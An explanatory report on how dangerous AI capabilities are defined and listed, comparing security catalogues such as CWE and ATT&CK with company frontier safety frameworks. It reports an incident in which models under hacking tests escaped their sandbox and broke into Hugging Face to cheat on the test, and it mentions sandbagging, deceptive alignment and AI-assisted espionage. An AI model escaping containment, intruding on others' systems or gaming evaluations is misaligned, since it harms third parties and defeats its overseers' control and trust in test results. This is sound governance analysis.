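# Maintaining public lists of dangerous AI capabilities

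## Security lists, capability lists and single-number measures

Frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time, have some abilities that could cause severe harm or help a person cause it, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through producing a pathogen. These abilities are called dangerous capabilities. A capability list is a public, numbered list that defines each one, and each item is called an entry. The idea comes from computer security, where practitioners share lists of software flaws and attack methods that anyone can read and cite by number.

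Regulators and other overseers need such a list because they can't decide which dangers to test for or which safeguards to require just from learning that a developer's new model is "more capable" than the last one. The model may have improved at mathematics, at hacking, or at something nobody measured. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By that standard, the same general improvement can matter a great deal for hacking and very little for building a nuclear bomb. Hacking takes place entirely online, and developers train models heavily on code because code is easy to check. Building a nuclear bomb still requires centrifuges and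 fissile material, which no model supplies.

### What the security lists contain

The OWASP Top 10 is a ranked list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, publishes it mainly to raise awareness. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the eighth edition, ranks Broken Access Control (A01:2025) first. This category covers failures to enforce limits on what each user may see or change. On average, 3.73% of the applications in OWASP's test data had at least one such flaw. OWASP also bases the ranking on how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows, which would explain why Cryptographic Failures ranks fourth despite a slightly higher share, 3.80%.

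OWASP's ten headings group much narrower items, with 40 under Broken Access Control. The items come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of flaw in software and hardware that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and the US government's cybersecurity agency sponsors. OWASP counted 968 items in the catalogue in 2025. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A typical entry, *CWE-89*, describes SQL injection, its consequences and its remedies. A program with this flaw pastes whatever a user types into a database command. An attacker can type a fragment of a command instead of a name, such as a condition that is always true, and the database returns every customer's records instead of one.

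CWE gives each kind of flaw a number. A related programme, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Apache Log4j logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. HackenProof, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws, files it under CWE-917. Many individual flaws can be of the same kind. GCVE's database page *CWE-89* shows 28,436 vulnerability records that refer to SQL injection. The same division would suit AI. "Finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities without human help" could be an entry on a capability list, like those in CWE, while the finding that a particular model did so on a particular date belongs in a separate record, like those in CVE.

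ATT&CK, also from MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE's *Get Started* page separates tactics, the attacker's reasons for an action, from techniques, the means. Technique T1566, Phishing, belongs to the tactic Initial Access. Its entry, MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), describes the act (sending deceptive messages to get into a victim's systems), names groups that have done it, such as Kimsuky and Sea Turtle, and gives advice on prevention and detection. The names matter because ATT&CK has a strict admission rule (the evidence a list requires before it adds an entry). MITRE includes only behaviour that someone has observed in the real world. The catalogue has grown from 96 techniques in May 2015 to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone in version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026. It is still incomplete. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum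 and colleagues, 2018), the project's design paper, refers readers who want a fuller account of the ways into software to CWE and a related catalogue, and warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist.

MITRE applies the same scheme to machine learning in ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its entry AML.T0051 is prompt injection, which MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines as crafting malicious inputs that cause a language model to act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics. Its admission rule is looser than ATT&CK's, because each technique is labeled Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized so that MITRE can include an attack before any criminal has used it. The labels need upkeep. An entry on phishing with deepfakes that MITRE created in April 2026 is labeled Feasible, although its references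 include a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup.

### Flaw, technique, capability and harm

A single theft of customer records can involve a flaw, a technique, a capability and a harm. The flaw is the careless database command in the shop's website, and the technique is the act of exploiting it. If the thief used an AI model, the capability is the model's ability to find that flaw and write a working attack. The harm is the loss of the records. Existing security lists handle flaws and techniques well, partly because investigators can examine a flaw in the code and can usually find traces of an attack in the logs.

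A capability is harder to identify because it is a disposition, a property that can be observed only under the right conditions. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), a philosophical paper on the nature of intelligence, uses the standard example of a glass, which is fragile even when untouched because it would break if struck. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition of the same form from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Testers see only performance. Repeated success is good evidence that a model has a capability, but failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the test did not bring it out.

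Letting a model process more text during a test raises its score more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models with far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models could also submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the study used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger increase in the budget added almost nothing.

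The cyber results bear most directly on danger. The institute's 71 "capture the flag" exercises required a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. All ten models that attempted them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do. The models received feedback after each attempt on whether it had succeeded. On another benchmark, a broad exam of expert knowledge, this kind of feedback greatly increased the benefit of repeated attempts. Providing it seems fair in a hacking test, since a real intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

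Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and controls what it sees and when it continues. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) kept the model and its reasoning setting fixed and changed only the scaffold. On a set of puzzle games, scores rose from one scaffold to the next, but so did the cost of running them, so the gain may have come from better organisation or simply from more computation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related observation about AI-assisted cyberattacks in June 2026. An espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025 received the company's maximum risk score, although the attackers used about as many ATT&CK techniques as medium-risk actors did. They differed in using an AI agent to link the stages of the attack, which a count of techniques would not have shown.

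An attacker needs more than an AI capability to cause harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. The models in that trial date from mid-2025, so the result is weak reassurance about current ones, but it shows why a list would need different evidence for "writes a feasible protocol" than for "enables a novice to produce a virus".

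The skill that finds a security hole in a network also helps the network's owner close it, so a capability should not be removed automatically, as a flaw would be. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

### Attacks on AI and harm done with it or by it

The intruders in that case were AI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat on the test. This was harm by AI, because nobody had attacked the models or told them to attack Hugging Face. Harm with AI is the more familiar case, in which a person uses a model as a tool, as in the espionage campaign. In an attack on AI, the target is the model or the application around it.

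Most existing AI security lists cover only attacks on AI, which follows from the definition of the field. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes AI security as the protection of AI systems against malicious actions that compromise their confidentiality, integrity or availability. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* sets out the 2026 edition, which begins with prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information and ends with improper output handling. All ten entries concern weaknesses of the application, and a model that helps its user break into somebody else's network need not have any of them. OWASP's December 2025 list for autonomous agents comes closer to covering harm done by AI, with an entry on rogue agents.

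Broader schemes also have limits. AVID is a database of evidence about AI failures, and its *Taxonomy Library* describes a taxonomy that covers ethics and performance as well as security. But the taxonomy still classifies failures, and a model that writes a working attack on request has in one sense succeeded at its task. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, has a sub-group for harmful misuse, but puts it in the same category as attacks on AI and ordinary system security.

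Sorting by intent does not solve the problem either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security, so misuse falls partly under each. A more useful distinction for a capability list is whether the AI is the target of an attack or the means of carrying it out. The security lists have begun to cover AI as the means as well. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But an ATT&CK entry records what an attacker did, and an overseer with a new model needs to know how much of such an attack the model could carry out, and for whom.

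### One number or a profile

The alternative to a list is a single-number measure, which gives one figure for a model's overall capability. Suppose two models each score 60 on a 100-point index of general ability. An overseer can see at once that they are equal and that both are ahead of last year's model, which scored 45. A lawmaker can impose a duty on every model above 50 in one line of text. A capability profile gives a separate level for each category, meaning a group of entries of the same kind, and does not add the levels up. The first model's profile might be high in cyber offence and low in biology, and the second model's the reverse. The first model would then need controls on who may use it for hacking and the second would need safeguards on biological questions, but the score of 60 does not show this difference.

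Real models improve unevenly. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations and found that the share of tasks within reach grew most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag exercises and much less on HealthBench and a software engineering benchmark. This is a reason to prefer a profile to a single number. But a profile has levels only for the categories that somebody thought to include, whereas a jump in the single number may alert an overseer to a change that no category covers.

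Whether such a list deserves an overseer's trust depends on three things. One is governance, which covers who acts as steward (the organisation that decides what the list contains and publishes it) and who can influence the steward's decisions. CWE has a government sponsor, a non-profit operator and a board with members from around the world. A capability list would be harder to govern because the companies that know the most about frontier models also have the most to lose from an unwelcome entry.

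Another difference is speed of revision. OWASP issues a new Top 10 roughly every three years. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

The hardest task is noticing what is missing from a list. OWASP concedes that its test data reflect the past and that testers may need years before they can reliably detect a new weakness at scale, so it chooses two of its ten entries by surveying practitioners. ATT&CK includes an attack only after someone has observed it. That delay is tolerable for phishing, but a list of severe dangers that worked the same way would gain some of its entries only after the harm had happened.

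## Existing lists of dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers already publish lists of dangerous capabilities, and they add capabilities without waiting for an attack. The lists are part of company safety frameworks, in which a developer states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

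Most frameworks attach duties to a threshold, the level of a capability at which a safeguard becomes necessary. For example, if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI has committed to halting its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The security lists carry no such duties, so MITRE takes on no obligation when it adds a weakness to CWE. A developer that adds a category to its framework commits itself to more testing and perhaps to holding back a product, which gives it a commercial reason to keep its list short.

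### What qualifies for a list

OpenAI spells out its admission rule in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Testers can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
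4. The harm is new, in the sense that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three categories meet the criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

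OpenAI lists five more capabilities as "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), and nuclear and radiological capability. Nuclear weapons meet the severity test, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to the research group because of the physical barriers and because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

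The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, recommends a similar rule but does not require that a risk be measurable. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: added risk compared with existing tools, severity, a credible path to harm, and speed or irreversibility. The difference matters most for deception. Hiding its abilities during tests makes a model both dangerous and hard to measure, so OpenAI's rule tends to keep that danger off the main list while it remains hard to detect.

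### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. Version 2 removed it and did not make it a research category. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on recording where AI-made content comes from. The company said it would still prohibit political manipulation with its products and investigate influence operations.

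The first reason depends on how OpenAI defines harm. A model that changed the result of a national election would not meet the threshold unless thousands of people died or were gravely injured, or the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI did not argue that its models were bad at persuasion. The second reason is better. An influence campaign is spread over many conversations and accounts, so a developer may find it more easily by monitoring real use than by testing a model before release. But this only concerns which safeguard works, and a company could monitor use and still keep the category on its list.

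Fortune (2025) reported that some outside experts praised the new version's clearer categories and greater attention to autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The framework is organised around these levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to cause severe harm by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company presented the addition as putting its earlier research on manipulation by generative AI into practice.

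OpenAI has since listed manipulation again in a different document. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework on 28 May to show how it complies with new laws, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

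OpenAI probably brought manipulation back more because of the new laws than because it changed its mind. It still sets no levels for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as the foundation of its approach, still leaves persuasion out. An overseer checking whether OpenAI considers manipulation a severe risk will therefore find a different answer in each document.

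### How the company lists change

Google DeepMind has revised its framework every seven to nine months. The first version, of May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The second, of February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in some domains and merged misalignment with machine learning research. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying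 on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

Anthropic changed the structure of its policy as well as its contents. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR lists the policy's categories as CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research and cyber operations. The earlier versions matched capability levels to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. The main sections now contain recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for risk reports and their external review. To find out which dangers Anthropic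 sees in a particular model, readers now need the risk reports as well as the policy. Anthropic also revises the policy more often. Sixteen months passed between versions 2.0 and 3.0, with only minor versions in between, but version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

OpenAI has revised its main framework least often, and in 2026 one of its models reached the framework's Critical level before the company had updated it. In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, a model then in development. Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that point until it had specified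 suitable safeguards, but did not describe them. The company worked them out over the following weeks, while it paused some of its training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, concluded that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the company was still using the existing thresholds.

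The Astra case is evidence both for and against such lists. OpenAI's definition was specific enough for the company to recognise the capability before release, which led it to take costly action. But OpenAI had defined the danger sixteen months earlier without deciding how to contain it.

Each company decides what its list contains. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also names the people who may propose changes to the Governance Framework, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel, and all of them work for the company. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but it gives them no right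 to propose an entry or to object when it removes one.

### Attempts at a common list

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to an agreed industry list. Its June 2025 taxonomy lists three domains on which the Forum saw consensus emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three domains. This agreement is modest, and the taxonomy describes what members already did without committing them to anything further.

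The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes into more detail and sets its members' cyber thresholds side by side. The thresholds repeatedly describe two kinds of model, one that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one that carries out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws that defenders don't yet know about, as a major step. The report recommends ATT&CK and the OWASP Top 10 as starting points for working out how attackers might use a model, so the security lists already influence how the companies think about AI.

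Some of the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomies classify tests or safeguards rather than dangers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, sorts kinds of test, distinguishing, for example, tests of the most a model can do from tests of whether its safeguards hold. Other papers classify tests and safeguards in biology. The Forum's *Publications* page dates each paper and shows no second edition of the risk taxonomy through July 2026.

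METR reads the companies' published policies, extracts the passages on nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and records which companies include each one. Its first comparison, in August 2024, identified elements common to the policies that existed then. The December 2025 version covers twelve companies and quotes their definitions at length, so readers can see how much the definitions under similar headings differ. But METR describes the companies' choices and does not propose a list of its own. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the policy METR had analysed within three months, and Google DeepMind replaced its own within five.

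The broadest collection is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in August 2024. They searched for existing classifications of AI risk and extracted 777 risks from 43 of them. They sorted each risk by cause, based on whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. They also sorted the risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains. By April 2025, updates had brought the total to more than 1,600 risks from 65 documents.

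That breadth also makes the repository harder for an overseer of frontier models to use. It covers discrimination, privacy and lost jobs, while dangerous capabilities have a single subdomain and misuse is classified elsewhere. The same danger can appear many times in different words because the researchers recorded what each source contained. The repository is useful for checking whether a shorter list has left something out, but a regulator could not require a developer to test for 1,600 overlapping risks.

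### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares seven of these documents. "Listed" means the document includes the danger as a category or as a named part of one. "Partly" means the company is still researching the danger or has set no firm levels for it. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the columns describe the versions that METR compared, which both companies have since revised.

| Category | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | OpenAI, Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, v3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic, v2.2 (May 2025) | Meta (as of December 2025) | Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) |
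|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Partly | Partly | Listed | Listed | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent | Listed | Listed |
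| Autonomy and loss of control | Partly | Partly | Listed | Absent | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Absent | Partly | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Large-scale fraud and scams | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Listed | Absent | Absent |

Only biological and chemical weapons and cyber offence appear in every column. The same pattern holds in METR's wider group of twelve companies, where eleven cover biological weapons in some form and ten name cyberattacks. Another, Cohere, mentions malware. Six name automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA name manipulation.

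The lists agree most on dangers that security agencies had a settled idea of before AI, and least on those where the model itself might be the threat or where the harm would not show up as deaths or physical damage. But the lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and the Forum's members discuss their thresholds together. If the lists all miss the same danger, comparing them will not reveal it.

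Whether a list includes fraud can depend on how the company builds the list. Meta starts from harmful outcomes and asks whether its model would uniquely enable them, and one of its cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage from scams. A company that starts from technical hacking skill could easily miss scams, since scammers can deceive people without breaking into anything.

The Forum also found that the cyber thresholds focus on unskilled attackers. They generally do not address what a well-resourced state hacking group could do with a model, although such groups may be able to cause the most harm.

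Two companies that list the same category may also mean different things by it. OpenAI rates a model High if it meaningfully helps a novice, which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft, as METR quotes it, also rates a model High if it helps someone with a science or engineering education to develop a known weapon, but rates it Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft, depending on how testers classified the people it helped.

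The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its cyber threshold, Amazon compares a model's help with other publicly available research and tools. As those tools improve, a new model adds less, so Amazon could judge it less dangerous than OpenAI would even if both ran identical tests. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each developer adds only a little to a danger that keeps growing. But a fixed baseline may restrict a careful developer after its competitors have already released similar models.

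### How close they come to the security lists

None of these documents gives the field a shared set of identifiers. Some companies label their own items, such as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and TS.1.1 in Meta's list of threat scenarios. These labels help readers of one policy, but no outside body uses them the way the security field uses CWE-89. OpenAI's labels differ even between its own two frameworks. It describes a cyber capability in almost the same words in both, but calls it Critical in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 3 in the Governance Framework, so a journalist or regulator who searched for one label would miss the other.

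The companies do better on public change history. Anthropic promises to log every change on its policy page and in the document itself. Google DeepMind lists all four of its versions, with dates, on its website. OpenAI appended a change log to version 2 and explained why it had moved or dropped categories and how it had split model autonomy into three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this log was incomplete. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to the Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

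However, a log written by the company covers only one document, a limitation that the security lists mostly avoid. Someone reading OpenAI's log would not learn that Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. METR's comparison helps fill that gap, but only when METR updates it.

The biggest weakness of the AI capability lists is their limited use of outside contributions. OWASP surveys practitioners, and CWE has an international board. By contrast, the developers consult outside experts only when they choose to, and the Forum bases its reports largely on discussions among its own members. A biologist who found that a model could help with a new kind of attack could tell the company or publish the finding, but would have no established way to get the capability added to a list.

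Scheduled releases are also rare. OpenAI makes the clearest commitment to a timetable among these documents, promising to assess its Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, though an assessment need not produce a new version. OpenAI reviews the Preparedness Framework's categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. In practice, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised their frameworks much more often than OWASP revises its Top 10. Because their revisions also change the company's own obligations, outsiders have to work out whether a new version reflects better knowledge of the danger, a new law or a wish for more freedom.

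## Defining an entry and the evidence it needs

OpenAI and Microsoft could rate the same model differently because their definitions differ on the skill of the person it helps. A shared list would have to settle such points in the wording of each entry. Whoever writes an entry has to decide what kind of thing it describes, how broad it is, where the neighbouring entry begins and which test results count as evidence.

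### Skill, task, workflow or outcome

An entry could describe a skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It could also describe a task (writing a working attack for a given flaw), a whole workflow (breaking into a company's network and copying its files) or an outcome (a hospital loses its patient records).

Skills are the easiest to test, but an overseer learns little from a skill score alone. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out that a high score on one hacking exercise doesn't show what a defender should protect. The Google DeepMind team studied whole attacks instead. They used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that have taken attackers the most time, money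 or expertise. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, so a model that does it quickly makes the attack possible for many more people. Speeding up a stage that was already easy changes much less. The team also found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and often neglect reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), avoiding detection and keeping access once inside.

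An entry should define the capability as a task or a workflow and give the outcome as the reason for listing it. Whether a hospital loses its records, for example, depends on its defences and backups as well as on the model, and testers cannot cause a real loss to find out. A list probably needs both tasks and workflows. A task deserves its own entry if it is a bottleneck, but a model that can do every task separately may still fail to link them. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 stood out because they linked tasks together.

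### How broad an entry should be

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, part of the April 2026 version of CWE, describes CWE's four levels of detail. A pillar is the most abstract. A class is narrower but typically applies to any programming language or technology. A base weakness has enough detail to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention, and a variant usually concerns one language or technology.

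MITRE makes the levels less subjective by naming five dimensions: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class typically specifies one or two of them, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. For example, Command Injection (CWE-77) is a class in which a program builds a command from an outsider's text. OS Command Injection (CWE-78) is a base because it specifies that the command goes to the operating system. Eval Injection (CWE-95) is a variant limited to instructions that run text as code.

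Some of these dimensions suit AI capabilities. Behaviour would describe what the model does, resource what it acts on, and technology the setting it works in. Programming language rarely matters. A capability list would also need two dimensions that CWE lacks: how much of the work a person does and how skilled that person is. The table applies the levels to invented examples.

| Level | Dimensions in CWE | Example for a capability list |
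|---|---|---|
| Pillar | No number given | Cyber offence |
| Class | 1 or 2 | Finds flaws in software |
| Base | 2 or 3 | Finds unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | Finds unknown flaws in web browsers without expert help or access to the source code |

Most entries should be at the base level. A broader entry such as "finds flaws in software" would cover every recent frontier model, so it would not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Narrower entries, or variants, would multiply with each new product and soon go out of date. MITRE chose a middle level for ATT&CK for similar reasons. Strom and colleagues explain that broad models of an attack's stages don't connect an attacker's actions to particular defences, while databases of individual exploits leave out the circumstances in which an attacker would use them.

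MITRE also marks some CWE items "prohibited", so nobody may file a real vulnerability under them. The AI page has this mark because it groups weaknesses rather than describing one. A capability list should treat "cyber offence" the same way, because an overseer reading a report filed there could not tell whether the model had written a phishing email or taken over a power station.

### Where one entry ends and the next begins

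MITRE notes that it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, and only four of the 17 weaknesses on CWE's AI page are specific to AI. Prompt injection, for example, appears in CWE as a program's failure to keep a user's text apart from the developer's instructions, and in ATLAS as the act of writing text that exploits this failure. A capability list might add a model's ability to write such text for use against other models. One incident could then correctly appear on all three lists, if each definition made clear which part of the incident it covered.

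Strom and colleagues compare two techniques by the attacker's objective, the actions taken, what each technique requires, and how a defender would detect or prevent it. In ATT&CK, deleting files to cover one's tracks is a different technique from deleting files to destroy the victim's data, although the command may be identical.

When deciding whether two capabilities need separate entries, the most useful questions are whether different tests would reveal them and whether different safeguards would contain them. Finding a software flaw and exploiting it differ in both ways. For example, a developer might let any user search for flaws in their own code but allow only approved security firms to write working attacks. The same tests and safeguards would cover writing phishing emails in French and in German, so a separate entry for each language would only make the list longer.

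An entry should also list the most similar entries and the cases that belong under each of them instead. On its *Contribute* page, MITRE tells anyone proposing a technique to identify the closest existing one and explain the difference. Many contributions end up as further evidence for an existing entry, and the same would probably happen with a capability list.

### Which test results count

Scores depend on the computing budget and on the software around the model, so a bare "passed" or "failed" means little. Each result should come with the tools the model had, its token budget, the number of attempts, the feedback it received and any help from people. An entry could require testers to keep raising the budget until scores level off, or to report that scores were still rising when the test ended. It should not set a fixed budget, because a budget that is generous today may look small in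 a year.

The number of attempts matters because many attackers can try again. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But someone using the model to break into a network has only a 10% chance if a first failure would alert the defenders and prevent further attempts. Entries should therefore state whether an attacker can easily try again after failing.

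Realism is harder to specify. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend tests with incomplete information, noisy data and active defences, and they measure how much the model reduces the resources an attacker needs. Their measures include how long the model takes compared with people or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The last measure is easy to overlook, but a model no better than an average criminal hacker could still be dangerous if it can attack ten thousand companies at once.

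Testers also have to decide whether to leave on the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the product, while testing with them off measures what someone could get by bypassing them or stealing the model. Safeguards can fail suddenly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which attacks developed automatically on openly available models also worked on closed ones. An entry should therefore count a capability as present if the model shows it with safeguards off, and also report the result with safeguards on. Otherwise a model could appear to lose or regain a capability each time someone patched or broke its safeguards.

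### Real incidents only, or graded evidence

MITRE gives ATT&CK and ATLAS different admission rules. Because ATT&CK covers only what real attackers have done, MITRE refuses hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. (A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission, to test it.)

The rule used to be looser. In the 2020 revision of ATT&CK's design paper, Strom and colleagues described four kinds of evidence:

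- "Reported" behaviour had public evidence of real use.
- "Reported, non-public" behaviour had confidential evidence of use, although the technique itself was publicly known.
- "Underreported" behaviour was probably in use, but the evidence was circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
- "Unreported" behaviour had no known use at all. It might come from published research, and MITRE could still include it if attackers seemed likely to adopt it.

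The present rule excludes the last group.

There are good reasons to require that each entry be linked to a real incident. People can invent far more attacks than anyone will ever carry out, and this requirement keeps out techniques that are too difficult or too useless for attackers to bother with. It also makes disputes easier to settle, because both sides can examine the same incident. This would help even more with AI, because a developer may exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers or play them down to avoid new duties, and a documented break-in is harder to dispute than a test the developer designed.

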